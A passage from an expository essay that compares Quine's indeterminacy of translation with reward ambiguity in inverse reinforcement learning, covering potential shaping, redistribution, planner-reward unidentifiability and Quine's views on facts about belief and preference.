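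Quine held that a bilingual's translations do not establish which manual is right. He granted that she pairs the sentences of the two languages in a settled way, and that something in her nerves may correspond to the pairing. But another bilingual could pair them differently and still be disposed to say all the same things within each language.

### The argument from above

So far Quine has only said that rival manuals are possible. In 1970 he argued for them from physics, which he called pressing the doctrine "from above". A. W. Moore's *The Underdetermination/Indeterminacy Distinction and the Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* mentions the kind of rival theories the argument needs. They give the universe different geometries and compensate with different accounts of how bodies shrink and stretch as they move. For example, theory A might hold that space is flat and bodies change size as they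 move, while theory B holds that space is curved and bodies keep their size. If the changes in A are chosen to match the curvature in B, every measurement comes out the same.

Quine's argument then runs as follows.

1. Take every observation sentence and attach every date and place to it. Some of the results are true and others false, whether or not anyone was there to look. Physical theories can contradict each other, as A and B do, and still fit all of these truths.
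2. A linguist who translates a foreign physicist begins by matching his observation sentences with her own.
3. She translates his theoretical sentences by analytical hypotheses, and what justifies these is, in substance, only that the observation sentences match.
4. A and B agree about observations, so her translations of his observation sentences don't settle which theory he holds.
5. In some cases, a manual that credits him with A and a manual that credits him with B will be about equally simple.
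6. New data won't separate the manuals, because A and B fit all possible data. Nor will questions about his theory, because he answers in his own language and each manual translates the answers in its own way.
7. No hidden fact remains to be found, so it makes doubtful sense to ask whether he really believes A or B.

Step 5 can fail if one manual is much simpler than the other, or if both are so cumbersome that we would credit the physicist with neither theory.

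Quine insisted that this indeterminacy is "additional" to the underdetermination of physics. Even if the linguist has decided that A is true, she can still translate the physicist as believing either A or B. How much indeterminacy this yields depends on how far the evidence underdetermines physics. Someone who thinks that only the most speculative theories are underdetermined need accept indeterminacy only for sentences about those theories. Quine himself thought that underdetermination extends to ordinary traits of ordinary bodies.

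Quine called arguments that start from the reference of single words pressing "from below", and cited an example by the philosopher Gilbert Harman. Mathematicians can identify numbers with sets in several ways. John von Neumann took each number to be the set of all smaller numbers, so 5 is {0, 1, 2, 3, 4}. Ernst Zermelo took each number after 0 to be the set whose only member is the number before it, so 5 is {4}. Both versions give the same arithmetic, but "3 is a member of 5" is true on von Neumann's and false on Zermelo's, so the choice of what number words refer to changes whether a whole sentence is true. Quine noted that the example is limited because nobody had a use for that sentence before mathematicians identified numbers with sets.

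### From argument to conjecture

Hylton objects to step 3 of the argument. A translation must preserve not only the links between sentences and stimulations but also the links among sentences, which make a person who accepts one sentence more or less likely to accept another. The foreign physicist, for example, infers claims about space from claims about length, and gives up some claims when he gives up others. A manual that lost these links would be a bad one even if it translated every observation sentence correctly. Perhaps two manuals could preserve both kinds of link and still disagree about whole sentences, but the argument doesn't show that they could.

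Quine became less confident in holophrastic indeterminacy. In his late work, Hylton reports, Quine called it a "conjecture", while he thought proxy functions gave a "trivial proof" of the inscrutability of reference.

Quine also came to doubt that step 1 was as simple as it looked. Swapping the words "electron" and "molecule" throughout physics produces a theory whose wording contradicts the original but which fits the same observations, and the two differ only in spelling. By 1975 he wanted rivals that could not be turned into each other by reinterpreting their terms, and he called the existence of such rivals an open question. Theories A and B fail this standard, because a believer in A can read B's word "length" as "length by an uncorrected ruler".

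This is in tension with step 5. If one manual turns the physicist's sentences into A and another turns them into B, the two manuals together let us convert A into B. So the rivals that make step 5 plausible probably differ only in wording. Quine had already allowed in *Word and Object* that someone might call two such manuals equivalent as wholes. He still thought the indeterminacy worth pointing out, because people translate bit by bit and assume that each sentence has its own meaning.

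### Why physics has facts and translation does not

If there are rival manuals of the sort Quine described, though, the evidence underdetermines both physics and translation, and he needs a reason to say that only translation lacks a fact of the matter. Moore explains that reason with a distinction. Accounts are *empirically equivalent* if they are compatible with the same possible evidence, and *physically equivalent* if they are compatible with the same possible distributions of the fundamental states that physics recognizes. Theories A and B are empirically equivalent but disagree about what is going on in the world, so if A is true, B is false. Quine thought the rival manuals would be physically equivalent as well, so that even a linguist who knew the position of every particle could not rule either one out.

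Quine's conclusion depends on *physicalism*, the view that two situations can't differ in any way without differing physically. Hylton quotes him as saying that even "the flicker of a thought" requires some change in the fundamental physical states. How strong this view is depends on what counts as physics. Moore takes physics to be whatever science deals with the fundamental states, so if souls existed, physics would have to cover them. On Hylton's stricter reading, Quine means a science that is continuous with present physics and has no separate psychological part. Physicalism in this sense could turn out to be false.

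Physicalism does not rule out facts about belief. Quine accepted that most statements about what people believe are true or false because of the state of their nerves, which also explains what they do and would do. He made an exception for cases such as a professed belief in the essential nobility of man, which may be hard to tell from lip service. When it is, he said, there is no fact of the matter.

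Someone who believes that meaning is determinate could therefore accept physicalism and look in the brain for the fact that determines the correct translation. Quine blocked this move with the further premise that only dispositions to behavior bear on translation. Late in his career he said that this behaviorism, not physicalism, was crucial to indeterminacy. Byrne (2023), in *Soames on Quine and Davidson*, sets out the resulting argument: if anything determines translation, truths about behavior do, but truths about behavior do not determine translation, so nothing does.

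Quine defended the behaviorist premise by pointing again to how people learn to talk. In psychology one may choose whether to be a behaviorist, he wrote, but "in linguistics one has no choice". Byrne replies that there can be more to a thing than the evidence for it. We learned about atoms from what we can observe, yet truths about what we observe do not determine that atoms exist. Likewise, a child might learn from behavior that "rabbit" refers to rabbits, even if behavior does not determine this. The reply seems right, and it leaves the behaviorist premise without the support Quine gave it. Noam Chomsky, too, denied that translation is any worse off than physics.

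The philosopher Scott Soames, whose book Byrne is reviewing, thinks that replacing truths about behavior with all the truths of physics gives a stronger argument. But he objects that this version depends on an ambiguity in "determine". In one sense, physical truths determine whatever they make necessary. It is plausible that they determine meaning in this sense if anything does, and Quine has not shown that they don't. In the other sense, they determine only what we could deduce from them by reasoning alone. They probably don't determine meaning in this sense, but they also don't determine that Soames owns a blue car. Byrne adds that an argument of this kind would make almost everything indeterminate, and he doubts that it was Quine's.

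Byrne sees more promise in a middle position, that the *use* of words determines their meaning if anything does. Use could include things other than behavior, such as the words people silently think in, without simply being defined as meaning.

George (2014), in *Quine's Indeterminacy*, finds different support for Quine in what people do when they say what someone else's words refer to. "This man is the father of that child" reports a natural relation that holds whether or not anyone discovers it. If "Smith's word 'rabbit' refers to rabbits" reported a relation of that kind, then several equally good translation manuals would show only that we couldn't tell which objects it holds between. But Quine took the sentence about Smith to mean only that a successful manual pairs Smith's word with our word "rabbit". If several manuals succeed, there is no further fact about reference for any of them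 to get wrong. This explains why Quine moved so easily from underdetermination to indeterminacy. This account won't persuade someone who thinks reference is a natural relation, perhaps a causal one.

On Moore's reading, if a word denotes rabbits, it is a fact that it does, since its speakers could have used it differently or never existed. But no fact settles the choice between this account and an equally good one on which the word denotes something else. Soames took Quine to deny that "rabbit" refers to rabbits. Byrne objects that this denial would also be right or wrong, and suggests that Quine should instead accept neither the claim nor its negation.

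### Trouble with the contrast

The contrast with physics requires that one of theories A and B be true and the other false. Quine wavered about this. At times he took what he called the *sectarian* attitude, on which our own theory is true and an empirically equivalent rival is not. At other times he took the *ecumenical* attitude and counted both as true. Hylton thinks the choice mattered little to Quine, because both attitudes count our own theory as true.

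Whether both A and B are true or only one is matters more for translation. If both are true, they describe one world in different terms, and choosing between them is no more factual than choosing between two translation manuals. If only one is true, there is a fact of the matter in physics, but then a theory could fit every possible observation and still be false. Quine can't consistently accept this, because he had written elsewhere that the world could in no sense deviate from what such a theory claims. He later described himself as settled in the sectarian attitude, which preserves the contrast between physics and translation but weakens his empiricism somewhat.

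George raises a problem about the facts that manuals have to fit, which are speakers' dispositions to assent and dissent. Quine must explain what makes a gesture or a sound an act of assent, and he can't appeal to inner agreement because he wanted only public facts. Repeating a speaker's remark back to him and noting his response helps a linguist identify assent, but it doesn't define assent. The answer most in keeping with Quine's views is that a sound counts as assent if a correct manual translates it as "Yes". But this definition is circular, because a manual is correct only if it fits the facts about assent.

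Byrne suggests that a movement might count as assent to a sentence if the speaker's disposition to utter that sentence helps to cause it. This avoids the circle, but it makes assent depend on a cause inside the speaker that others can only infer. Quine eventually said that a good manual is one that makes for smooth conversation. George points out that Quine never explained what smoothness is, or why more than one manual should achieve it.

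### A test for whether there is a fact

*Essays on indeterminacy* (Taylor, 2013) gives a precise account of what Quine meant by "no fact of the matter" and connects it with his physicalism and his notion of compatibility. The phrase needs a definition, and Quine could not use two natural ones. He could not say that the sentences in question are neither true nor false, because he wanted to state all of science in a logic that makes every sentence one or the other. He also could not say that the world lacks certain items called facts, because he held that only physical objects and sets exist.

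On this account, no fact decides between two conflicting manuals exactly when they are physically equivalent. Let w stand for any possible arrangement of the fundamental physical states, and let @ be the actual arrangement. Manuals M and N are physically equivalent if

for every w, M is compatible with w if and only if N is compatible with w.

Quine's arguments, even if we grant all their premises, establish only that

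M and N are both compatible with @.

The premises of these arguments are that M and N both fit the speakers' actual dispositions and that nothing else bears on translation. It follows that both manuals fit the actual world, but not that both would fit or both would fail if the speakers had been disposed to talk differently.

An invented case shows the gap. Suppose a people who have never left the Earth say that one stone has more "mora" than another when it is harder to lift. "Mora" could mean weight or mass. A stone taken to the Moon keeps its mass and loses most of its weight, but these speakers would have no idea what to say about its mora there. If their dispositions are all that matters, both translations fit. If they had been disposed to say that the stone loses mora on the Moon, only "weight" would have fitted. The translations are therefore not physically equivalent, and by Quine's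 definition there is a fact about which is right. Yet it is hard to see what that fact could be. His definition is too strict, and the weaker condition comes closer to what people ordinarily mean by indeterminacy. It also agrees with Taylor's more general proposal that indeterminacy involves underdetermination by more basic facts.

We can use the two conditions to test any attribution that has a rival. We ask whether both accounts fit all the actual physical facts, and whether, however the physical facts had been, either both accounts would fit them or neither would.

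| Rival accounts | Do both fit the actual physical facts? | Would they fit or fail together in every case? |
|---|---|---|
| The Roman baker ate bread with olives, or bread with cheese | No | No |
| "Mora" means weight, or mass | Yes, if only dispositions matter | No |
| The number 5 is {0, 1, 2, 3, 4}, or {4} | Yes | Yes |

If the actual physical facts exclude one account, as they do for the baker's breakfast, there is a fact of the matter even if nobody can find it out. If both accounts fit those facts, but other possible facts would have fit only one of them, there is indeterminacy in the weaker sense. Two accounts meet Quine's own definition only if any possible physical facts that fit one would also fit the other.

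The test can't determine which physical facts an account has to fit. Someone who thinks that meaning depends partly on the brain might look for a state in the speakers' heads that tracks mass rather than weight, and might answer "no" to the first question about "mora". Quine would answer "yes" because he had already decided that only behavior counts.

Quine's definition of a fact of the matter also creates a problem for his physicalism. In the dissertation *The Asymmetry Between Quine's Indeterminacy of Translation Thesis and Underdetermination of Theory* (2003), Gaudet likewise concludes that Quine's notion is a physicalist one. But if "no fact of the matter" just means "no physical difference", then physicalism is only the claim that there is no physical difference without a physical difference. That is trivially true, and it gives no reason to reject non-physical facts about meaning. To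 use physicalism as a premise, Quine needs a notion of fact that isn't defined in terms of physics. We can avoid this problem in the test by asking whether both accounts fit all the more basic facts, and leaving open whether those facts are all physical.

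## Reward functions that fit the same behavior

A line of algebra can turn one reward function that fits an agent's behavior into infinitely many others that also fit it. Quine, by contrast, could argue only that rival translation manuals for a whole language are possible.

Whether a reward function fits an agent's behavior depends on the agent's planner, which we can treat as a function p that takes a reward function R and returns a policy. R *fits* an observed policy π if p(R) = π, and *reward ambiguity* is the set of all reward functions that fit. (The technical term is partial identifiability.) Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how large this set is for the planners that IRL researchers usually assume. With these planners, the agent either always takes a best action or takes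 better actions more often than worse ones. They assumed an observer who has unlimited data and knows the environment, so the ambiguity they found does not come from a lack of data.

### Scaling

If we multiply every reward by the same positive number, every total is multiplied by that number too, so the same option still has the highest total. The woman at the corner walked on to the café because 3.6 is more than 3. If her rewards were ten times as large, she would compare 36 with 30 and still walk on to the café.

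This holds for an agent who always takes the best action. For a noisy agent, whose choice probabilities are proportional to exp(Q/σ), the noise level σ also matters. With σ at 1, the woman walked on about 65 percent of the time. Multiplying her totals by ten, to 36 and 30, would raise that to more than 99 percent unless we also multiplied σ by ten. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how travelers choose routes, notes that scaling the rewards leaves a noisy agent's behavior unchanged only if the noise scales too. An observer who doesn't know σ therefore can't infer how strong the agent's wants are, because strong wants with a lot of noise can produce the same choices as weak wants with little noise.

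According to the same review, adding a constant to every reward is safe only if the agent's choices can't change the number of steps. Suppose the direct way home takes one step and is worth 5, while a detour takes three steps and is worth 4 in total, with no discounting. If we add 1 to the reward for each step, the direct way is worth 6 and the detour 7, so the agent changes its route. If every path goes on forever, all paths have the same number of steps, so the constant doesn't affect which one the agent chooses.

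### Potential shaping

The computer scientist Andrew Ng and two colleagues introduced potential shaping in 1999. Give each state s any number Φ(s), called its *potential*. Then change the reward for going from s to s′ by action a to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor, which we wrote as β in the coffee example. At each step, the agent gains the discounted potential of the state it enters and loses the potential of the state it leaves. Along a path through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the added terms come to

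[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contributes γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so these cancel. The same happens at every later state, and after n steps all that remains is

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

If the path goes on forever and γ is below 1, the first term shrinks to zero. If the path ends, the first term is zero because the definition requires end states to have a potential of 0. In both cases the total changes by −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent starts. All paths from that state change by the same amount, so their order stays the same, as does the order of any averages over them.

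Suppose a hungry man can walk to café X, where the meal is worth 10 to him, or to café Y, where it is worth 6. The walks are worth 0, and γ is 1. Let Φ(start) = 0, Φ(X) = 10, Φ(Y) = 6 and Φ(end) = 0.

| Step | Original reward | Added terms | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting out for X | 0 | 10 − 0 | 10 |
| Eating at X | 10 | 0 − 10 | 0 |
| Setting out for Y | 0 | 6 − 0 | 6 |
| Eating at Y | 6 | 0 − 6 | 0 |

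Going to X is still worth 10 in total and going to Y is worth 6, so he goes to X as before. But all the reward has moved from eating to setting out. Under the original rewards he walks in order to eat, whereas under the new ones he enjoys setting out for a café and gets nothing from the food.

Even if eating at café X is now worth 0 to him, he still prefers it to leaving hungry, because shaping also lowers the value of leaving. Suppose he can leave without eating, and that doing so was originally worth 0. Shaping subtracts 10 from every step out of X, so leaving is now worth −10, and he still prefers eating by 10.

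The potentials don't have to match the value of the meals. With Φ(X) = 100 and Φ(Y) = 0, setting out for X is worth 100 and eating there is worth −90. A man with these rewards loves setting out for X and hates the meal, but leaving hungry would be even worse, at −100. His totals are still 10 for X and 6 for Y, so he behaves exactly like the other two men.

### What noisy choices add

If the meal at Y is worth 6 to a man who always takes the best option, he goes to X whether the meal there is worth 7, 10 or 1,000 to him. Potential shaping is therefore only part of the ambiguity for agents like him, and Skalse and colleagues describe all of it. The observer can choose any number for how good it is to be in each state. He then gives the best actions just enough reward to produce those numbers, and gives every other action less than it would need to produce them.

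If the man's choices are noisy, his mistakes show how much better one option is than another, because he makes costly mistakes less often. Taking logarithms in the noisy formula gives

log [π(a | s) / π(b | s)] = [Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)] / σ,

where π(a | s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. An observer who sees the woman walk on 65 percent of the time, and knows that σ is 1, can work out that walking on is worth about 0.6 more to her than stopping. But, as Rawat and Rust note, behavior determines only such differences. The totals could be 3.6 and 3, or 103.6 and 103.

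This is why potential shaping doesn't change a noisy agent's behavior either. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, gives a short proof. Let r(s, a) be the reward for an action, averaged over the states it might lead to. For a noisy agent, the value of being in a state is

V(s) = σ log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/σ),

summed over the actions available there, and Q(s, a) is r(s, a) plus γ times the average of V over the states that might come next. Suppose that shaping lowers every Q in state s by Φ(s). By the formula for V, the value of the state falls by Φ(s) too. We can check that the supposition is consistent by working out the new Q:

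r(s, a) + γ·avg Φ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ·avg [V(s′) − Φ(s′)] = Q(s, a) − Φ(s).

The terms in Φ(s′) cancel, so the solution we supposed satisfies the equations, and they have only one solution. The value of every action in a state therefore falls by the same amount. The differences between actions stay the same, and so do the probabilities of choosing them.

Conversely, if two reward functions of the form r(s, a) produce the same noisy policy in the same environment, with the same noise and discounting, they must differ by potential shaping. Kang credits this result to the economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar, who published it in 2002, and to Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, who proved it for IRL. Counting the unknowns makes the result plausible. With n states and m actions in each, a reward function has nm numbers. A policy has only n(m − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state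 must add up to 1. That leaves n numbers undetermined, and a potential has exactly n numbers, one for each state. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result from finite sets of states and actions to much more general ones, including continuous ones.

Economists usually stipulate the reward of one action in each state. The policy then determines all the other rewards. Kang calls this stipulation a normalization rather than a restriction, because it does not limit which preferences the model can represent.

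However, the stipulation does affect how we would describe the person. Suppose the hungry man's choices are noisy and show that he prefers eating at X to leaving hungry by 10. An observer who stipulates that leaving is worth 0 will conclude that the meal is worth 10 and describe a man who eats for pleasure. One who stipulates that eating is worth 0 will conclude that leaving is worth −10 and describe a man who eats to avoid hunger. Both observers have the same evidence and predict the same behavior.

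### Redistribution over outcomes

So far, the ambiguity has concerned when a reward arrives. Skalse and colleagues also describe a kind that appears when an action can have more than one result. Two reward functions R₁ and R₂ differ by *redistribution* if, for every state s and action a,

Σ P(s′ | s, a) R₁(s, a, s′) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) R₂(s, a, s′),

where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to s′, and both sums run over all possible next states. In other words, the rewards for particular outcomes may differ as long as each action's average reward stays the same.

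Suppose a bakery sells a surprise bag that is equally likely to contain an almond croissant or a plain one. Ana values an almond croissant at 10 and a plain one at 0, while Ben's values are reversed. The bag is worth 5 on average to each of them, so both choose it over a bread roll that is worth 4 to either of them.

Now suppose the baker puts an almond croissant in nine bags out of ten. The bag is now worth 9 on average to Ana, who still buys it, and 1 to Ben, who takes the roll. Their earlier choices matched only because the two outcomes were equally likely.

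The rival reward functions can also diverge much further than this. Let x be the reward for an almond croissant and y the reward for a plain one. Any x and y that satisfy 0.5x + 0.5y = 5 fit the behavior at the old odds. The bag's expected reward at the new odds, 0.9x + 0.1y, can still be any number L, because the two equations have a solution for every L. If L is 100, x is 123.75 and y is −113.75. If L is −100, x is −126.25 and y is 136.25. Both pairs average 5 at the old odds, but at the new odds the bag's expected reward is 100 under the first pair and −100 under the second.

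Skalse and colleagues prove in general that wherever the probabilities change, you can pick any average reward for the action and find a reward function that fits the old behavior and gives that average under the new probabilities. A reward function inferred in a simulator could therefore be useless on a real street where the same actions have slightly different probabilities. An engineer who only wants to reproduce good behavior under the old probabilities can ignore the problem.

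If we attach rewards only to states and actions, and not to outcomes, this ambiguity disappears from the mathematics, because buying the bag has a reward of 5 for both Ana and Ben. But this 5 is an average over croissants that they like to different degrees, and it would no longer be correct if the recipe changed. The simpler notation leaves out the difference between Ana and Ben, and we still can't tell which of them we are watching.

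Skalse and Abate later proved that two reward functions rank all policies in an environment the same way exactly when some combination of scaling, potential shaping and redistribution turns one into the other. So even an observer who knew the agent's complete ranking of policies, including policies it would never adopt, could not tell apart reward functions that differ only by these changes.

Two reward functions can have very different values and still rank policies the same way. Skalse and Abate note that multiplying a reward function by a million leaves its ranking of policies unchanged. Reward functions with similar values can also disagree. If a reward function's values are all close to zero, its negative has nearly the same values but ranks policies in the opposite order.

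### An unknown planner

The results so far assume that the observer knows the planner and that the planner is fairly good. But people often choose badly, and their mistakes aren't always random. An observer who watches a beginner lose at chess every evening and assumes that she plays well must conclude that she likes losing. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that treating mistakes as random noise doesn't solve this problem, because a person who repeats the same mistake will still mislead the observer.

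They therefore ask what the observer can infer if he has to work out the planner as well as the reward function. They assume he knows the environment and the policy completely, so he can already predict every action. He must find a pair (p, R) for which p(R) = π, which they call *decomposing* the policy.

Suppose a man always chooses cake over fruit. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three pairs that fit any policy. In this case, the pairs are as follows.

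| What the man is like | Reward for cake | Reward for fruit | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational and fond of cake | 1 | 0 | Take whatever has the highest reward |
| Anti-rational and averse to cake | −1 | 0 | Take whatever has the lowest reward |
| Indifferent and acting by habit | 0 | 0 | Take cake, whatever the rewards are |

Every pair (p, R) of a planner and a reward function has an anti-rational counterpart that fits the same policy. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that does given any reward R what p would do given −R. Then −p given −R does what p does given R, because the two minus signs cancel, so (−p, −R) fits any policy that (p, R) fits. An observer who can explain all of a person's behavior as a pursuit of certain things can therefore explain it equally well as a thoroughly incompetent attempt to avoid them.

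Armstrong and Mindermann's unidentifiability theorem is more general still:

for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.

Let p be the planner that returns the policy π for every reward function R, meaning p(R) = π. A policy alone therefore places no restriction on the reward function, so the man who always takes cake could want anything.

Much of the ambiguity remains even if we don't count something that ignores rewards as a planner. For any reward function R₀, we can define a planner p that returns π for R₀ and the optimal policy for every other reward function. This planner responds to rewards in nearly every case, and still p(R₀) = π. To exclude it, we need a reason to think that people's planners don't have arbitrary exceptions like this one, and watching the man eat cake doesn't give us one.

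An observer who reasons with probabilities faces the same difficulty. To judge how likely the man's behavior is under a certain reward function, the observer must average over all the planners the man might have, weighting each by its probability. The observer can't learn those probabilities from the behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the problem to David Hume's argument that we can't derive what ought to be from what is. They argue that favoring the simplest pair of planner and reward function doesn't solve it either.

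They also show how badly things could go for someone who acts on the man's behalf. The *regret* of a policy π under a reward function R is how much worse π does than the best policy for R. They use a bound that Everitt and colleagues had proved in 2017 for a machine whose reward signal may be corrupt. If rewards can be anything between −1 and 1, then for every policy π,

max over R of regret(π, R) ≥ ½ · max over π′ and R of regret(π′, R).

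The right-hand side is half the worst result any policy could have under any reward function. So whatever the helper does, the result is at least half that bad under some reward function that fits the man's behavior.

We can check this with the dessert example, where a helper has to choose cake or fruit for the man. The worst mistake is to choose the one worth −1 when the other is worth 1, for a regret of 2. If the helper chooses cake with probability q, the expected regret is 2(1 − q) if the man loves cake and hates fruit, and 2q if he hates cake and loves fruit. These add up to 2, so at least one is 1 or more, and the helper minimizes the worst-case expected regret by tossing a coin. Watching the man choose cake for years doesn't reduce that worst case, because without assumptions about his planner, his choices rule out neither possibility.

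This bound is for the worst case, so helpers may usually do better. Most people would serve the man cake and would probably be right, but they would be relying on an assumption about how people choose. The theorem shows that they couldn't have inferred that assumption from his choices alone.

### Belief and utility

If an observer doesn't know what an agent believes, different combinations of beliefs and wants can also explain the same choices. Suppose Clara doesn't care whether she gets a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains tomorrow or one that pays a dollar if it stays dry. She may think rain has a probability of 0.5 and value a dollar equally in either case. Or she may think rain has a probability of only 0.25, but value a dollar three times as much on a wet day, when she needs a taxi. Then the rain ticket is worth 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 to her and the other is worth 0.75 × 1 = 0.75. More generally,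 a ticket that pays x dollars if it rains and y dollars if it stays dry is worth 0.5x + 0.5y on the first explanation and 0.75x + 0.75y on the second. The second value is always 1.5 times the first, so Clara ranks all such tickets the same way on both explanations. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* shows that infinitely many probability assignments fit the same preferences, and concludes that choices can't test whether the usual assignment describes what a person believes. Observers can infer beliefs if they already know what someone wants. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players in which the researchers assumed that servers want to win, and used the direction of their serves to infer how each player thought direction affected the chances of winning.

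### The counterparts in Quine's argument

Much of this resembles what happened to Ruth and Paul, who offset a difference over "gavagai" with a difference over "tolu".

| Inferring rewards | Translating speech | What they have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Stimulus meaning | Each covers what someone would do in situations that may never come up |
| Potential shaping | Proxy function | Each changes the parts systematically so that the whole stays the same |
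| Trading the planner against the reward function | Holism | The evidence tests several assumptions together, so a change in one can make up for a change in another |
| Trading belief against utility | Collateral information | Behavior reflects what people take to be true mixed with something else, and does not separate the two |

None of these matches is exact. Quine's linguist may present any stimulation she likes, but a policy covers only the states of one environment. What Ben would do if nine bags in ten contained an almond croissant is already one of his dispositions, and Quine would have counted it as evidence. The ambiguity from redistribution therefore depends on a narrower idea of behavior than Quine's. Potential shaping doesn't depend on it in the same way, because if rewards may vary with the state the agent reaches, the added terms cancel along every path, however likely the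 path is.

This makes potential shaping the closest counterpart to Quine's proxy functions. Ruth and Paul agree about the sentence "Gavagai" but disagree about the word. Two observers whose reward functions differ by shaping likewise agree about which whole paths are better but disagree about which steps make them better. However, part of a path also has a total reward, and the two functions can give different totals for it. If someone stops the hungry man outside café X, he has already collected 10 according to one function and nothing according to the other. Proxy functions create no comparable difference, because part of a sentence, such as "London is", has no truth value.

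Changing both the planner and the reward function so that they still fit the behavior produces much deeper disagreement. One observer thinks the man likes cake and another thinks he hates it, so they disagree about the whole and not just its parts, which makes their dispute more like holophrastic indeterminacy. But Quine allowed his translators much less freedom. The anti-rational planner corresponds to a manual on which the speakers sincerely assent to whatever they think is false. Quine's rule about sentences that speakers never give up would exclude that manual, but Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem has no such rule for planners.

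The comparison with Quine is loose in another way. An exact calculation shows how a change in Clara's assumed beliefs can be offset by a change in her utilities, provided that a dollar can be worth more to her in one kind of weather than in another. Quine offered no such calculation for offsetting a change in what speakers are assumed to know about flies with a change in what "Gavagai" means.

Researchers have proved that rewards inferred from behavior are ambiguous, whether or not the planner is known. Quine had a proof only for the inscrutability of reference, and he eventually called holophrastic indeterminacy a conjecture. The IRL theorems are possible because "fits" has an exact meaning in IRL, p(R) = π. Proving that two translation manuals could fit all of a community's dispositions to speak and still contradict each other would require a precise enough definition of "fits" for manuals,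 and nobody has given one.

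## The view that there is no fact about what a person prefers

In section 45 of *Word and Object*, Quine extended the indeterminacy of translation, without waiting for a proof, to what people believe, wish for and strive after. Someone who thinks no reward function is really the woman's own can start from that passage.

### Reporting a wish as acting a part

Quine began with two ways of reporting speech. We can repeat a man's exact words, which Quine thought was almost like reporting a bird call. Or we can report that the man said he was tired of the city. For the second kind of report, we imagine the state of mind behind his remarks and say what would come naturally to us, in our own language, if we were in that state. Quine called this "an essentially dramatic act", and thought we could usually rate the result only as more or less faithful. How far we may depart from the man's words depends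 on why we are reporting them.

When we report someone's belief or wish, we usually have no remark of theirs to compare the report with. We imagine being in their situation and quote the response we imagine giving. We do this even with animals. When a mouse runs for a hole, we picture ourselves in its place and say that it wants to get away.

The account so far describes only how people ascribe wishes, and a dramatic method might still arrive at the truth. Quine doubted that there is always a truth to arrive at, and his reason comes from translation. If there were always a fact about what a speaker believes, "gavagai" would mean "rabbit" exactly if he were disposed to apply it to all and only the things he believes to be rabbits. That would settle the dispute between Ruth and Paul. If nothing settles it, there can't always be such a fact about belief. Quine concluded that the indeterminacy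 affects "intentional notions generally", meaning believing, wanting and other states that are about something. The same argument applies to wants. If it were a fact that a speaker who asks for a gavagai wants a rabbit and not rabbit parts, we would know what his word refers to.

This argument is no stronger than the indeterminacy thesis it starts from, including that thesis's behaviorist premise. It also does not undermine many ordinary reports. "He believes there is a rabbit there" can mean that he would, if asked, assent to a sentence that has the same stimulus meaning for him as "There is a rabbit there" has for us. The same report about a dog requires only that the dog be disposed to treat rabbits differently from other things. Quine suspected that people are confident about the remaining reports partly because they can test so many others in this way.

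Quine adopted what he called a double standard for words like "believe" and "want". He agreed with the philosopher Franz Brentano that we cannot explain these words without using more words of the same kind. Brentano took this as a reason for a separate science of such states, but Quine thought it suggested that a science of them would be empty. When we want to describe "the true and ultimate structure of reality", he wrote, we should mention only exact quotations and the physical constitution and behavior of organisms. He accepted talk of wishes in daily life and thought we could not manage without it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he denied such words a place in serious science but did not call them meaningless.

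Under this policy, the kiosk owner can say that the woman would rather have the café's coffee. A complete account of the world would include her nervous system, her walk to the café and what she would do if the café moved, but not what she wants. Quine later accepted that there are facts about most beliefs, so the case against facts about preference is strongest in his 1960 book.

### Taking the red box and wanting the rabbit to live

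Some of what we call preference would still appear in the complete account. For example, a man might be disposed to take a red box over a blue one if we offered him both. On Quine's terms, this disposition is as factual as stimulus meaning.

Quine did not think that every statement about what would happen is factual. For example, whether Caesar would use the atom bomb or catapults if he were in command today depends on how much of the real Caesar we carry over into the story. He thought statements about dispositions were factual because dispositions are "built-in, enduring structural traits". To call a dry sugar lump soluble is to say that its structure is like that of lumps that have dissolved, and people could say this before anyone knew what the structure was. In the same way, to say that the man would take the red box is to say something about the state of his nerves, even if nobody can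 yet describe that state. We do have to describe his options physically, as in "the red box", because a description like "the box he thinks holds his wedding ring" brings a belief back in.

Desires with a content are different. Suppose one of Ruth and Paul's informants opens a trap whenever he finds a rabbit in it. Ruth says he wants the rabbit to live, while Paul says he wants the rabbit parts to go on belonging to a living animal. Both reports predict the same movements and, when each is combined with its author's translation manual, the same answers to any question. If only dispositions count, nothing makes Ruth right and Paul wrong about this desire.

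Their disagreement is harmless, though, because anyone who wanted to help the informant would open the trap whichever report they accepted. A rival report that would matter in practice predicts different behavior. For example, if he opens the trap to annoy the trapper, he would lose interest once the trapper stopped minding. We would need holophrastic indeterminacy, which is unproved, or some other argument to get rivals that matter in practice and still fit all his dispositions.

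A reward function assigns numbers to physically described steps, so it need not inherit the indeterminacy of content. It also isn't a disposition, since the woman's dispositions are her policy and many reward functions fit that policy. Someone who denies that any one of them is hers can therefore set aside Quine's dramatic projection and rely on two premises: many reward functions fit, and only dispositions count.

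### What Quine later wrote about values

When Quine returned to the subject of wanting in his one essay on ethics, *On the Nature of Moral Values* (1978), he sounded much less skeptical. He described a dog idling near a tree that has a turnip behind it. The dog may ignore the turnip because it doesn't know the turnip is there, because it doesn't want one, or both. Quine concluded that motivation consists of "belief and valuation intertwined".

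The same difficulty arose with Clara's tickets, where different beliefs and utilities explained the same choices. But Quine did not conclude that there is no fact about what the dog wants. We could learn more by leading the dog around the tree and seeing whether it takes the turnip.

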